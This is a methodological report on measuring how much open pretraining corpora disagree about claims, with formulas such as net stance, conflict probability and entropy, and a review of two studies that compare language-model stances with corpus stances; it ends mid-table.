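# Estimating how much a language model's pretraining text disagrees about a topic

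## Hedging, training text and the need for a baseline

A language model gets most of its knowledge and phrasing from a very large collection of text, written by people who disagree much more about some questions than others. Researchers with access to such a collection can search it, count the documents that support or oppose a statement, and record where those documents come from. The counts give an estimate of how much disagreement about the statement the training text contains. One proposed use of the estimate is to interpret *hedging*, which is wording that a model uses to signal uncertainty or avoid committing to an answer.

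*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), which evaluated language models on yes-or-no questions, gives a typical example. The researchers told the models to answer yes or no, and on most topics, including mathematics, the models mostly did. On abortion and LGBT rights, the models were more likely to avoid a direct yes or no and give a more balanced reply, but the rate of balanced reasoning never exceeded 0.11 for any topic, model or setting and was usually zero. The researchers concluded that developers can "hard-code" models to avoid a direct answer, but they inferred this from the replies, which could have other explanations.

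A model may give a noncommittal reply because its training text was divided. A model trained on thousands of pages for and against legal abortion, for example, has learned to continue the argument in either direction. The evidence may also be weak, in which case a careful human writer would hedge too, whatever most pages assert. Or developers may have rewarded caution on sensitive subjects in a later stage of training, to avoid giving offence. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) give two competing explanations for models' political answers in general, biases in the training data and developers' deliberate choices about how a model should behave. They also found that the prompt can affect the answer. When they put 24 politically sensitive issues to nine models, some positions shifted with the prompting technique, and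 on disputes between countries with different languages the models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used.

A contested subject doesn't always produce a hedge, either. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes how three models answered questions about consensus science from users who sounded sceptical. None of the three gave false balance. Llama, Meta's model, roughly tripled its use of language asserting the consensus. Qwen, from Alibaba, asserted the consensus somewhat more often but in a softer register, which the researchers call "surface hedging". Because a model can soften its tone without changing its position, anyone who measures hedging has to decide whether to count tone or position.

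A researcher cannot tell from a hedge alone what produced it. "People disagree about this" may be an accurate report of divided text, reasonable caution about thin evidence, or a habit instilled by later training. Telling these apart requires a *baseline*, the amount of hedging one would expect given the training text or the evidence. Suppose a model hedges equally on two claims, and a count shows that documents split evenly on one and nineteen to one on the other. Divided text could explain the first hedge, but it is a poor explanation of the second, which perhaps comes from weak evidence or later training. Even for the first claim, the count shows only that divided text is a possible cause, because a developer may have trained the model to be cautious on subjects that people argue about.

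### How a model comes to hedge

In *pretraining*, one stage of building a language model, developers train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, the *pretraining corpus*. A *token* is the unit in which a model processes text, usually a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and tokenizers differ, so token counts for the same corpus differ too. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports 156 billion tokens in a corpus called C4, while *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports 175 billion.

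Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but follows instructions poorly. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). After pretraining, the models go through two shorter stages of training on selected text, one to improve skills such as mathematics and coding and one to teach them to handle long documents. Post-training then starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and in reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for answers that pass a check.

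*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B at 5.93 trillion tokens and the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to 1. Post-training can still have a strong influence on hedging, because developers use it to shape how a model answers. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, built their preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct partly to encourage concise replies. Data that favoured cautious replies on politics could presumably teach hedging in the same way, and no count of the pretraining corpus would reveal that influence.

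Researchers can search both pretraining data and later training data when developers publish them. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports counts of set phrases in pretraining corpora and in the fine-tuning and preference data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It warns that a phrase found in preference data may be one that training discouraged, because those data include rejected answers as well as chosen ones. The same warning applies to hedging phrases.

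Open models also let a researcher stop training partway. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity, applied only supervised fine-tuning to the Olmo 3 7B base model, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. A similar design could show at which stage hedging appears. However, the base model often gives inconsistent or invalid answers to direct questions, and it is hard to score the caution of a reply that does not address the question.

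### The open corpora

Most of this work uses five families of open corpora, two of them in more than one version. Nearly all of them draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. The table lists their main features.

| Corpus | Date | Tokens | Make-up | Models trained on it | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Crawl of April 2019 | 156 billion | English web pages | T5, Switch Transformer | Dodge and colleagues |
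| The Pile | 2020 | 387 billion | Papers, books, code and web text | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Soldaini and colleagues |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 580 billion | Web pages only | Falcon | Soldaini and colleagues |
| RedPajama v1 | 2023 | About 1.2 trillion | A reproduction of the training data of Meta's LLaMA | INCITE | Soldaini and colleagues |
| RedPajama v2 | 2023 | 30 trillion | Web pages, lightly curated | Left to developers to filter before use | Soldaini and colleagues |
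| Dolma | Crawls of 2020 to 2023 | 3.06 trillion | 81% web pages, 13% code, 3% Reddit, 2% academic papers | Early OLMo models | Soldaini and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 | Crawls up to December 2024 | 5.93 trillion | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematical web pages | Olmo 3 | Ettinger and colleagues |

Dolma 3 is the current one among these. Ai2 released it with the models on 20 November 2025, according to its *Olmo 3* announcement, and *The Value of Not Knowing* shows that researchers were still building on Olmo 3 a year later. Newer open training data has since been released. IFM, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, released its K2 Horizon models with their training data on 3 September 2026, as reported in CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced a set of small models, also with training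 data, on 30 November 2026.

A count becomes less reliable the more the corpus differs from the model's training text. Dolma has several versions, and a researcher studying OLMo 2 can easily pick the wrong one. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the developers of OLMo 2 took its web pages from a different collection, DCLM, and only some of the smaller parts, such as academic papers and Wikipedia, from Dolma 1.7. *Who Put the I in AI?* therefore treats phrase rates in Dolma 1.7 as approximations for OLMo 2, whereas for models trained on The Pile, the corpus matches the training text.

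These corpora are also a selected part of the web. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filters for spam, length, language and the like left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They then drew the final training mix from that pool, giving science and software much more weight than they have on the web and repeating the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times. A document's *exposure*, or how often a model saw it in training, can therefore differ a good deal from how often it occurs in the pool.

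Selection can also remove one side of an argument or much of a subject. C4 excludes every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues found that this filter removed a disproportionate amount of text about LGBTQ+ identities. LGBT rights was one of the two topics on which the models in the opening case avoided a direct answer, and a count of opinion on it in C4 would omit the removed text. The count would still describe the training text of a model trained on C4, but it would be a bad guide to any model whose developers filtered differently.

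Researchers cannot make such a count for most widely used models, because commercial developers do not publish their corpora. Soldaini and colleagues observed in 2024 that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their data, in some cases not even its size, and that the strongest downloadable models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, also came without their training data. Little had changed by September 2026, when CNA reported that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose neither the data nor the techniques behind their models. In November, Ai2 also complained that researchers often receive only a model's final weights, the numbers that training produces. A researcher who wants to explain why a commercial model hedges has to use an open corpus as a stand-in and assume that the unpublished corpus is similarly divided on the topic.

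### From a claim to a count

An estimate takes five steps: state the claim, find documents that bear on it, label each document's stance, label its source, and combine the labels into a number. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, carried out most of these steps on Dolma 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile.

A *claim* is a single statement that a document can support, oppose or leave open. An example is "Abortion should be legal in the first twelve weeks", whereas "abortion" alone is a topic. The wording matters because a page that defends a twelve-week limit supports this claim but opposes the claim that abortion should be legal throughout pregnancy. Ceron and colleagues worked with eight broad policy positions, such as an expanded social welfare state, but questioned the models using narrower statements, such as that childcare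 should be free for all parents at least three days a week.

Finding the documents is hard mainly because the corpus is so large. Ceron and colleagues could not classify all of Dolma 3, so they excluded code and mathematics and drew a random sample of 500,000 documents. Removing text in other languages left 473,837. Their classifier marked about 6 per cent of these, some 28,000 documents, as leaning left or right. That is plenty for studying broad policy positions, but a sample of this size might contain only a handful of documents about a narrow claim. The alternative, searching the corpus for particular words, finds more documents on the subject but misses those that express the same thought in other words.

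A document's *stance* is whether it supports the stated claim, opposes it or is neutral. Two annotators on the project labelled 200 documents by hand, and the researchers used these labels to check a language model before using it to label documents at scale. The annotators agreed closely on environmental protection but much less on restrictive financial policy, so some of the uncertainty in a stance count is already present in the human labels.

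*Source type* is the kind of publication a document comes from, such as a journal article, news report, blog or forum post. The corpora record this only in part. Dolma separates Reddit and academic papers from the rest, but about four fifths of it is "web pages", a category that includes newspapers, company sites and personal blogs. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages of Dolma 3 by topic and quality but not by format, which would have been closer to source type. In practice, a researcher has to infer the type from the web address or the text. Ceron and colleagues similarly used web addresses to identify news outlets of known political leaning, as a check on their classifier.

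An older and simpler count shows why the label is useful. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2 per cent were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times* and zero in articles from Al Jazeera, so the figure for the whole corpus described neither outlet.

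To combine the labels, a researcher calculates a figure such as *net stance*, which ranges from -1 (every document that takes a side opposes the claim) to 1 (every such document supports it). The researcher also has to choose whether to count documents or tokens. Academic PDFs account for 13.6 per cent of the tokens in the Dolma 3 mix but only about 2 per cent of its documents, because they are long. Where researchers and bloggers disagree, counting documents will therefore give the researchers much less weight than counting tokens.

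The chain ends with an estimate of how much the text disagrees. Explaining a hedge also requires a measure of how much the model hedges on the same claim, and few studies have both. Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances on a scale where a score near zero means that a model's answers waver between agreement and disagreement. A model that answered half the time with a flat yes and half with a flat no would score zero without ever hedging.

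### Three views of the counts

On the most favourable view, the counts are already a usable baseline. If documents disagree about a claim, a model trained on them can be expected to hedge, and hedging well beyond that level needs another explanation. Ceron and colleagues come closest to stating this view when they describe training data as a "lever for monitoring" the behaviour of models, but they write about political stance and claim only a correlation, so this report has extended their argument to hedging.

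A more cautious view is that researchers should estimate the errors in the baseline and adjust its counts before comparing them with a model's behavior. Searches miss documents and classifiers mislabel them, possibly more often on one side than the other. This view, too, is reconstructed from the known weaknesses of these steps, not taken from a particular author.

The third view, also a reconstruction, is that a model should hedge according to *evidential quality*, meaning how strongly the available evidence supports a claim. On this view, counting pages for and against a claim measures the wrong thing, because the counts may reflect how often people repeat themselves.

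## How disagreement becomes a number

Several formulas compute a disagreement score from the counts of supporting, opposing and neutral documents, and they can rank the same topics in opposite orders.

### Measures for a single claim

The simplest figure is the *support share*, p, which is the number of supporting documents divided by the number that take either side. Net stance, written S from here on, holds the same information on a different scale:

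S = (support − oppose) / (support + oppose) = 2p − 1

Both figures show which side is ahead. To find out how divided the documents are, a researcher can work out how often two of them would clash. Suppose we draw two stance-bearing documents at random. The chance that the first supports the claim and the second opposes it is p(1 − p), and the reverse order is equally likely. This gives the *conflict probability*:

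2p(1 − p) = (1 − S²) / 2

The conflict probability runs from 0, when every document takes the same side, to 0.5, when the sides are equal. A split of nineteen to one has a net stance of 0.9 and a conflict probability of 0.095. The conflict probability changes little near an even split. In The Pile, for example, Ceron and colleagues counted 1,140 documents for law-and-order policies and 1,568 against. These counts give a net stance of −0.16 but a conflict probability of 0.49, almost the maximum.

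The conflict probability is also the same whether 90 per cent of documents support a claim or 90 per cent oppose it. This symmetry is normal for measures of division, and every measure that *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) considers gives the same value to a distribution of opinions and its mirror image. Showing which way the documents lean requires reporting net stance as well.

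Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, define the same quantity for people instead of documents and call it "contention". They divide it by its highest possible value so that scores run from 0 to 1. With two stances, this gives 4p(1 − p), twice the figure used here. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of a model called Delphi on controversial US political issues, also uses the doubled form. The formula used here allows the same document to be drawn twice. This makes no practical difference with thousands of documents, but for a claim with one supporting document and one opposing document, the formula gives 0.5 even though the two are certain to conflict.

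### Three topics of 1,000 documents

The treatment of neutral text can matter more than the choice of formula. The table shows three invented topics, each with 1,000 relevant documents.

| Topic | Support | Oppose | Neutral | Net stance | Conflict probability, stance-bearing documents | Conflict probability, all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly neutral | 50 | 50 | 900 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
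| Evenly split | 450 | 450 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| One-sided | 900 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The mostly neutral topic and the evenly split topic have the same net stance and the same conflict probability among documents that take a side. But two documents drawn from the full 1,000 conflict about 0.5% of the time on the mostly neutral topic and about 40% of the time on the evenly split one. Two documents can conflict only if both take a side, so if f is the share of documents that do, the conflict probability for the whole set is f² × 2p(1 − p). Here f is 0.1 for the mostly neutral topic and 0.9 for the evenly split one.

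The one-sided topic is much less divided than the mostly neutral topic when only documents that take a stance are counted (0.18 against 0.5), but much more divided when all documents are counted (0.18 against 0.005).

Dori-Hacohen and colleagues found a similar drop in real data. Their contention score for the 2016 US presidential election was 0.89 among voters and 0.31 once they added the estimated 41.1 per cent of eligible people who did not vote. On Twitter, contention among tweets that took a side on the election was high throughout the autumn. When they included all the other tweets they had collected each day, it was low except for peaks around events such as the debates and election day. The score for participants alone measures how divided they are, while the score that includes everyone else measures how often anyone would run into the dispute.

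A figure for the whole set means little unless the researcher states which documents the set includes. If 9,000 irrelevant pages are included in the evenly split topic and counted as neutral, its conflict probability falls from 0.405 to about 0.004. To prevent this, Ceron and colleagues have their classifier record whether a text discusses the issue separately from the stance it takes. Discussing a related subject does not count. Only texts that discuss the claim without taking a side should be counted as neutral.

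### Several rival answers, or many claims

Some questions have more than two answers. Documents might credit an invention to four different people, and a count of support and opposition for one inventor would miss most of the disagreement. The usual measure here is *entropy*, which is higher the more evenly the documents spread over the answers:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of documents that give answer k. With logarithms to base 2, four equally common answers have an entropy of 2, and a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent has an entropy of about 1.36. Because the maximum rises with the number of answers, *A Multi-Factorial Analysis of Polarization on Social Media* (2023) divides entropy by log n, where n is the number of possible answers. It applies this measure to the opinions users encounter and to the sources in which they encounter them. The score depends on how many answers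 the researcher lists. For example, an even split between two inventors scores 1 if the researcher lists only those two, but 0.5 if the list also includes two candidates whom no document mentions.

Neutral documents should not be counted as another answer in the entropy formula. If they were, the mostly neutral topic in the table would have an entropy of 0.57 and the one-sided topic 0.47, so the mostly neutral topic would look more divided even though its documents almost never clash. Contention avoids this problem because Dori-Hacohen and colleagues treat a lack of stance as conflicting with nothing.

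Another measure is the share of claims in a collection that at least one other passage in the corpus contradicts. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) defines it for *atomic facts*, which are short, self-contained statements that a reader can check independently. A fact is inconsistent if some set of documents in the corpus refutes it, no matter how many documents agree with it.

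This suits an encyclopedia, where a single contradiction usually means that an editor has something to fix, but it is a crude measure for a web corpus. All three topics in the table would count as contradicted, as would almost any claim that enough people write about. If one document in a thousand rejects a claim, the chance of finding at least one rejection is about 10 per cent among 100 documents and 63 per cent among 1,000. A larger corpus will therefore appear more contradictory than a smaller one even when the mix of opinion is the same.

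### Why an average score can hide a dispute

A researcher can score documents by how strongly they support a claim instead of sorting them into three groups. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate documents from 1 (strongly against a US Supreme Court decision) to 5 (strongly supportive). They averaged the scores for each case and converted the average into a probability that a document supports the decision.

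The average shows which way the documents lean but not how far apart they are. If all 1,000 documents on a case score 3, they don't disagree, and the mean is 3. If 500 score 1 and 500 score 5, the documents are evenly split between opposite views, but the mean is still 3. A straight-line conversion gives a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

The standard deviation distinguishes universal neutrality, where it is 0, from a split between the extremes, where it is 2. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, measures of this kind are suitable because consensus usually does not depend on whether the shared opinion is neutral or extreme. But these measures assume that the distances between categories are known, and a step from 3 to 4 may not equal a step from 4 to 5. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) reports broad agreement among researchers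 that single ratings on such scales should not be analysed like measurements of length or weight.

Cees van der Eijk's coefficient of agreement needs only the order of the categories. It is one of five measures that Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, compare. It equals 1 when all documents fall in one category, 0 when they spread evenly over all of them, and −1 when they split evenly between the two ends. For K categories, of which F contain any documents, the basic formula is

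A = U × (1 − (F − 1) / (K − 1))

where U = ((K − 2)TU − (K − 1)TDU) / ((K − 2)(TU + TDU)).

TU and TDU are counts of sets of three categories in which two contain documents and one is empty. TU is the number of sets where the empty category lies outside the other two, and TDU is the number where it lies between them. If only categories 1 and 5 contain documents, categories 2, 3 and 4 all lie between them, so TDU is 3 and TU is 0. Then U is −12/9, and multiplying by 3/4 gives −1. For uneven distributions, the method cuts the bar chart into layers and takes a weighted average of their scores.

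Di Martino and colleagues found that this coefficient responds strongly to the distance between two camps. It classed a distribution with two nearby peaks as unpolarised and one with two distant peaks as polarised. This is useful if mild and fierce disagreement should affect a model differently. Another of their five measures, the bimodality coefficient, often classed a single lopsided peak as two, so it is unsuitable for subjects such as vaccination, where one camp is much larger.

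The conflict probability can also account for the distance between stances. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues suggest letting the conflict between two stances take any value from 0 to 1 when the stances lie on a spectrum. If we divide the gap between two scores by 4, the average conflict is 0 if every score is a neutral 3, 0.25 if the scores split evenly between 2 and 4, and 0.5 if they split evenly between 1 and 5. This again treats the steps between scores as equal. It is safest to publish all five counts, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

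### Wording and breadth

Rewording the claim can change the result even when the documents stay the same. For example, a corpus might contain 1,000 documents on abortion, of which 200 support legal abortion throughout pregnancy, 500 support it only up to twelve weeks, and 300 support a complete ban. On the claim "Abortion should be legal in the first twelve weeks", 700 documents support and 300 oppose, so the net stance is 0.4 and the conflict probability is 0.42. On "Abortion should be legal throughout pregnancy", 200 support and 800 oppose, so the net stance is −0.6 and the conflict probability is 0.32.

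Claims that include a reason are especially hard to label. In one of the court cases that Xu and colleagues used, the claim is that states cannot ban in-person religious gatherings during a pandemic *because* the First Amendment protects religious exercise. A document that opposes the bans on economic grounds agrees with the conclusion but doesn't address the reason. One labeller could reasonably call it supportive and another neutral.

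Broad topics cause a different problem because they can combine claims that attract different levels of disagreement. Ceron and colleagues define a "liberal society" as one that favours civil rights, minority protections, gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights. Suppose that 800 documents on gender equality support it by 95 to 5 and 200 documents on same-sex marriage split evenly. The combined conflict probability is 0.24, far above the 0.095 for gender equality and far below the 0.5 for same-sex marriage. A researcher who used 0.24 as the baseline for a model's answers on same-sex marriage would wrongly conclude that the model was hedging more than the disagreement in its training text could explain. Researchers should therefore count the same claim in the corpus that they put to the model, even though a narrow claim leaves fewer documents to count.

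Combining groups of writers has a similar effect. In the survey behind the religious-gatherings case, 77.4 per cent of Republicans, 29 per cent of Democrats and 53.6 per cent of all respondents agreed with the court. These shares correspond to conflict probabilities of 0.35, 0.41 and 0.50, so the public as a whole was more divided than either party. Two forums can produce a very divided corpus even if the members of each agree with one another. Separate figures for each source type would show when this happens.

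### Documents, tokens or sources

Each unit of counting gives some writers more influence than others. Suppose ten journal articles of 10,000 tokens each support a claim and ninety forum posts of 200 tokens each oppose it. The share of text supporting the claim is 10 per cent by documents and 85 per cent by tokens. If the articles come from eight journals and the posts from a single forum, the share is 89 per cent by sources.

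Developers often publish enough information to compare units for a whole corpus. The tables that *OLMo-Detect* reproduces for OLMo 2's training data, for instance, list tokens, words, bytes and documents for each part. Tokens are the unit closest to what a model learns from. But a 10,000-token article may discuss the claim in only one paragraph, and counting all its tokens would exaggerate its weight. Counting only the tokens in the relevant passage is better but takes more work.

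Counting documents is simpler, but pages from one outlet often share an editorial line, so they are not independent observations. Ceron and colleagues therefore resampled whole web domains when they estimated the uncertainty in their counts of pages from left- and right-leaning news outlets. Counting sources goes further by giving each outlet equal weight, so an obscure blog counts as much as a national newspaper.

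### Mixed documents and apparent conflicts

A single document can contain both sides of a disagreement, as an encyclopedia article on abortion may. Ceron and colleagues instructed their classifier to label a text "neutral" if the positions in it are balanced. The 900 neutral documents in the mostly neutral topic could therefore be 900 dry legal summaries or 900 accounts of a fierce debate. If they were evenly balanced accounts, and we labeled a random passage from each document instead of the whole document, the conflict probability for the whole set would be 0.5 instead of 0.005.

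The distinction matters a good deal for hedging, because a model that hedges is presumably imitating text of the form "supporters argue this, critics argue that". A fourth label, "mixed", would preserve this distinction. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues let a person hold two conflicting stances in their general model, but they found this version very hard to estimate and assumed one stance per person in practice.

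Other documents only seem to conflict. "Unemployment is rising" may be true in one year and false in the next, and the legal drinking age differs between countries. Semnani and colleagues report that their system sometimes flagged facts from different periods as contradictory because the statements lacked dates. It also mistook rounding differences and reports of belief for contradictions, though "Alice believes Earth is flat" does not contradict "Bob believes Earth is round". Similarly, a news report that a senator opposes a bill is not itself a statement against the bill.

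Differing definitions of a term are harder to classify. Semnani and colleagues count them as real inconsistencies, and they made up 10.6 per cent of the 331 inconsistencies confirmed in their dataset. Another researcher might regard two such statements as compatible. Adding a date, a place and a definition to the claim removes most of these cases. A researcher may still want to count them separately, since a model could hedge on an undated question because the answer changed over time.

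### Weighting the documents

So far each document has counted once. In the weighted form, document i has a weight wᵢ, and sums of weights replace the counts. If W₊ is the total weight of supporting documents, W₋ that of opposing documents and W that of all documents, including neutral ones, then

S = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

and the conflict probability is 2W₊W₋ / (W₊ + W₋)² among stance-bearing documents and 2W₊W₋ / W² in the whole set. Setting every weight to 1 gives back the ordinary formulas.

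Weights can represent how often the model saw each document. *OLMo-Detect* reproduces tables showing what percentage of each part of OLMo 2's later-stage training data the developers drew into a sample. A value of 400 means that the model saw that part four times, so its documents would get a weight of 4. If the model saw the 100 opposing documents in the one-sided topic seven times each and the supporting documents once, the net stance would fall from 0.8 to 0.125 and the conflict probability would rise from 0.18 to 0.49. This kind of repetition will probably remain common. In tests on small models, Ettinger and colleagues found that repeating better pages more often consistently worked better than keeping only the best pages and repeating them all equally.

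Weights can also represent independence, for example by dividing one vote among all the copies of an article. A hundred copies then count as one author's opinion, even though they have a hundred times the exposure of a single copy. Researchers need exposure weights to explain a model's behaviour, and independence weights to find out how many people or organisations hold each view.

### Which measure for which hedge

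The right measure depends on the kind of hedging under study. If a researcher asks a model the same yes-or-no question many times, the support share is the obvious comparison for the share of "yes" answers. If the researcher wants to judge whether the model should qualify its answer to a direct question, the conflict probability among stance-bearing documents is a better guide, because the question already directs the model to the dispute. If the model adds "this is controversial" to a general description of a subject, the conflict probability for the whole set and the share of mixed documents are more relevant, because most text on the subject may never mention the controversy.

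For factual topics such as dates and places, the share of claims contradicted at least once in the pretraining text shows how often the model could have seen a contrary statement. It is a poor guide to how strongly the model should hedge, because a claim contradicted by a single mistaken page counts the same as one contradicted by a thousand pages.

An advantage of entropy is that researchers can calculate it for both the corpus and the model. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) samples several answers to a question, calculates the entropy of the distinct answers and marks the question as highly uncertain if the result exceeds a threshold. Applying the same formula to the answers in the corpus would give a matching baseline. But this comparison would detect only a model whose answers vary between samples. A model that hedges by replying "historians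 disagree" every time has an entropy of zero.

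## The case for using corpus counts: two studies of corpora and models

Corpus counts can serve as a baseline for hedging only if models resemble their training text on disputed questions. Two studies looked for this resemblance by comparing opinions in open corpora and in models on the same subjects. Xu and colleagues searched five corpora for documents about narrow legal claims, while Ceron and colleagues classified random samples of text on broad policy positions. In both studies, most models leaned the same way as the text.

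### Thirty-two Supreme Court rulings

Xu and colleagues took their claims from a survey that asked Americans about 32 US Supreme Court rulings, on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. Between 1,500 and 2,158 people answered each question. The survey provided carefully worded claims and let the researchers test a rival explanation, that a model's opinions might resemble the public's more than those in its training text.

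The researchers collected documents with What's In My Big Data, a tool for searching large corpora. For each ruling, they searched for phrases on the subject and the names of the two parties. For a ruling on lethal injection, the terms were "lethal injection", "capital punishment", "Baze" and "Rees". They kept only documents under 4,000 words, partly because the model that scored them could not process longer ones. In Dolma, 5,903 documents matched the search for a gun-control ruling, but only 1,570 were short enough. The number kept from Dolma ranged from 57, for a ruling on when police need a warrant to enter private property, to 2,005, for one on immigrants who arrived as children.

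Llama-3-70B scored each document or marked it as unrelated, and the researchers averaged the scores for each ruling. To check the scores, a research assistant labelled a random sample of documents using the same instructions. The study reports the sample size as 80 documents in the main text and 60 in the appendix. The assistant's labels and the model's had a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean they ranked the documents in the same order. A second person also labelled 20 of the documents. On those, the correlation was 0.76 between the two people's labels and 0.70 between the assistant's and the model's, so the model agreed with the assistant nearly as closely as the second person did.

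A further check recalculated each average 100 times, leaving out a random 20 per cent of the scores each time. The results barely changed, so the averages don't depend on a few unusual documents. The keywords could still have favoured one side, because every recalculation used documents found with the same keywords.

Xu and colleagues then asked eight models the 32 questions. They used three prompt formats, presented the options in both orders, and sampled five answers to every version, so each model gave 30 answers per ruling. Only two of the models, both versions of OLMo 7B, had certainly been trained on one of the five corpora as published. For most of the others, the researchers used the nearest public corpus as a stand-in.

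Across the 32 rulings, the OLMo model that had both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning gave answers that correlated with the Dolma scores at 0.63. The other OLMo model's answers correlated at 0.57. A correlation of 0.63 means the corpus scores account for about 40 per cent of the variation in the answers, but with only 32 rulings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.80.

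These results would mean less if the models matched the public equally well, but both OLMo models matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the survey respondents. The researchers compared the two correlations using the Williams test, which accounts for the correlation between corpus and public. Comparing them directly is unreliable because both use the same model answers, and the corpus and the public may themselves agree.

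With so few rulings, the gap between two correlations must be large for the test to find it significant. If a corpus and a survey correlate at 0.3 and a model correlates with the corpus at 0.6, then by the standard formula the model's correlation with the survey would have to be about 0.23 or lower. Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, and the test did not find that difference significant.

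Two older models did not fit the pattern. T0's answers correlated significantly only with those of the public as a whole, although C4, its nearest public corpus, gave the highest correlation of the five corpora. The answers of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with any corpus. Xu and colleagues suggest that its opinions may come from text in other languages.

### Eight policy issues

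Ceron and colleagues drew every document with equal probability instead of selecting by keyword. Besides Dolma 3, they sampled about 194,000 documents from RefinedWeb, 175,000 from The Pile and 188,000 from Dolmino 3, the selected text that Olmo 3 is trained on after its main pretraining. They also examined about 145,000 documents from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 224,000 from its preference data. These sets let them compare models with their training text at several stages.

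Their first classifier, which combined two language models, sorted documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by 1.77 to 1 in Dolma 3, 2.55 to 1 in The Pile and 6.28 to 1 in the fine-tuning data. The real imbalance may be larger than these ratios, because on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found only 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles but 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones.

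A second classifier, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled stance on eight policy issues. The researchers tested it on their 200 hand-labelled documents. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 across the issues. The classifier's *precision*, the share of its labels that were right, averaged 78 per cent and was lowest for law and order, at 69 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of the correct labels that it found, averaged 84 per cent.

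The figures for single issues are rough. Only 26 to 68 of the 200 documents took a side on any given issue, so a few mistakes could shift the precision for that issue by several points.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, combined these with 12 sets of instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement and more than half a million per model. A model might agree with a statement merely because of its wording, but if it also agrees with the reversed version, the two answers cancel out.

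Across the eight issues, the models' stances correlated with those in their training text at 0.88 on average. The weakest correlation, 0.66 between Pythia and The Pile, was not statistically significant. Pythia is a base model, and the researchers found that base models answered inconsistently, which tends to weaken any correlation.

For most models, the match was already present after pretraining. An earlier version of the study, which examined OLMo 2, reported correlations of 0.88 between the base model and its main pretraining text, 0.91 between the base model and the text from the next stage, and 0.93 between the preference-tuned model and its preference data. Post-training made the stances stronger and more consistent but mostly did not change their direction.

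### Why the results support a baseline

The best argument for the first view is that two quite different methods gave similar results. A poor choice of keywords could have distorted the court study but not the policy study, which didn't use keywords. The two studies also used different classifiers, covered different subjects and tested mostly different models, so errors in both are unlikely to have produced the same pattern by chance.

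The base models already lean in the same direction as the pretraining text, which suggests that models' political positions don't come only from post-training. Counts of pretraining text are therefore a reasonable place to look for an explanation of their answers. A researcher could use the text to predict how a model would behave without further training, and treat a large departure from that prediction as a sign of some other influence.

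The case for stand-ins is stronger because the corpora are similar. Ceron and colleagues found that the stances in their four pretraining sets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, although they came from different developers who filtered the web differently. A commercial developer's unpublished web text could well show similar leanings. Xu and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed, also matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, another corpus of web text, better than it matched the survey respondents.

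A defender of corpus counts could reasonably argue from this evidence that a count is the obvious place to start when a model's answers are hedged. A count costs little compared with retraining a model, uses published data, and has predicted which side models' answers favor on a wide range of subjects.

### How divided the text is

Ceron and colleagues report net stance but not how often documents conflict. The net stances and conflict probabilities in the table were calculated from their published counts for OLMo 2's training data, rather than taken directly from the study.

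| Issue | Support, pretraining | Oppose, pretraining | Net stance, pretraining | Conflict probability, pretraining | Conflict probability, fine-tuning data | Conflict probability, preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
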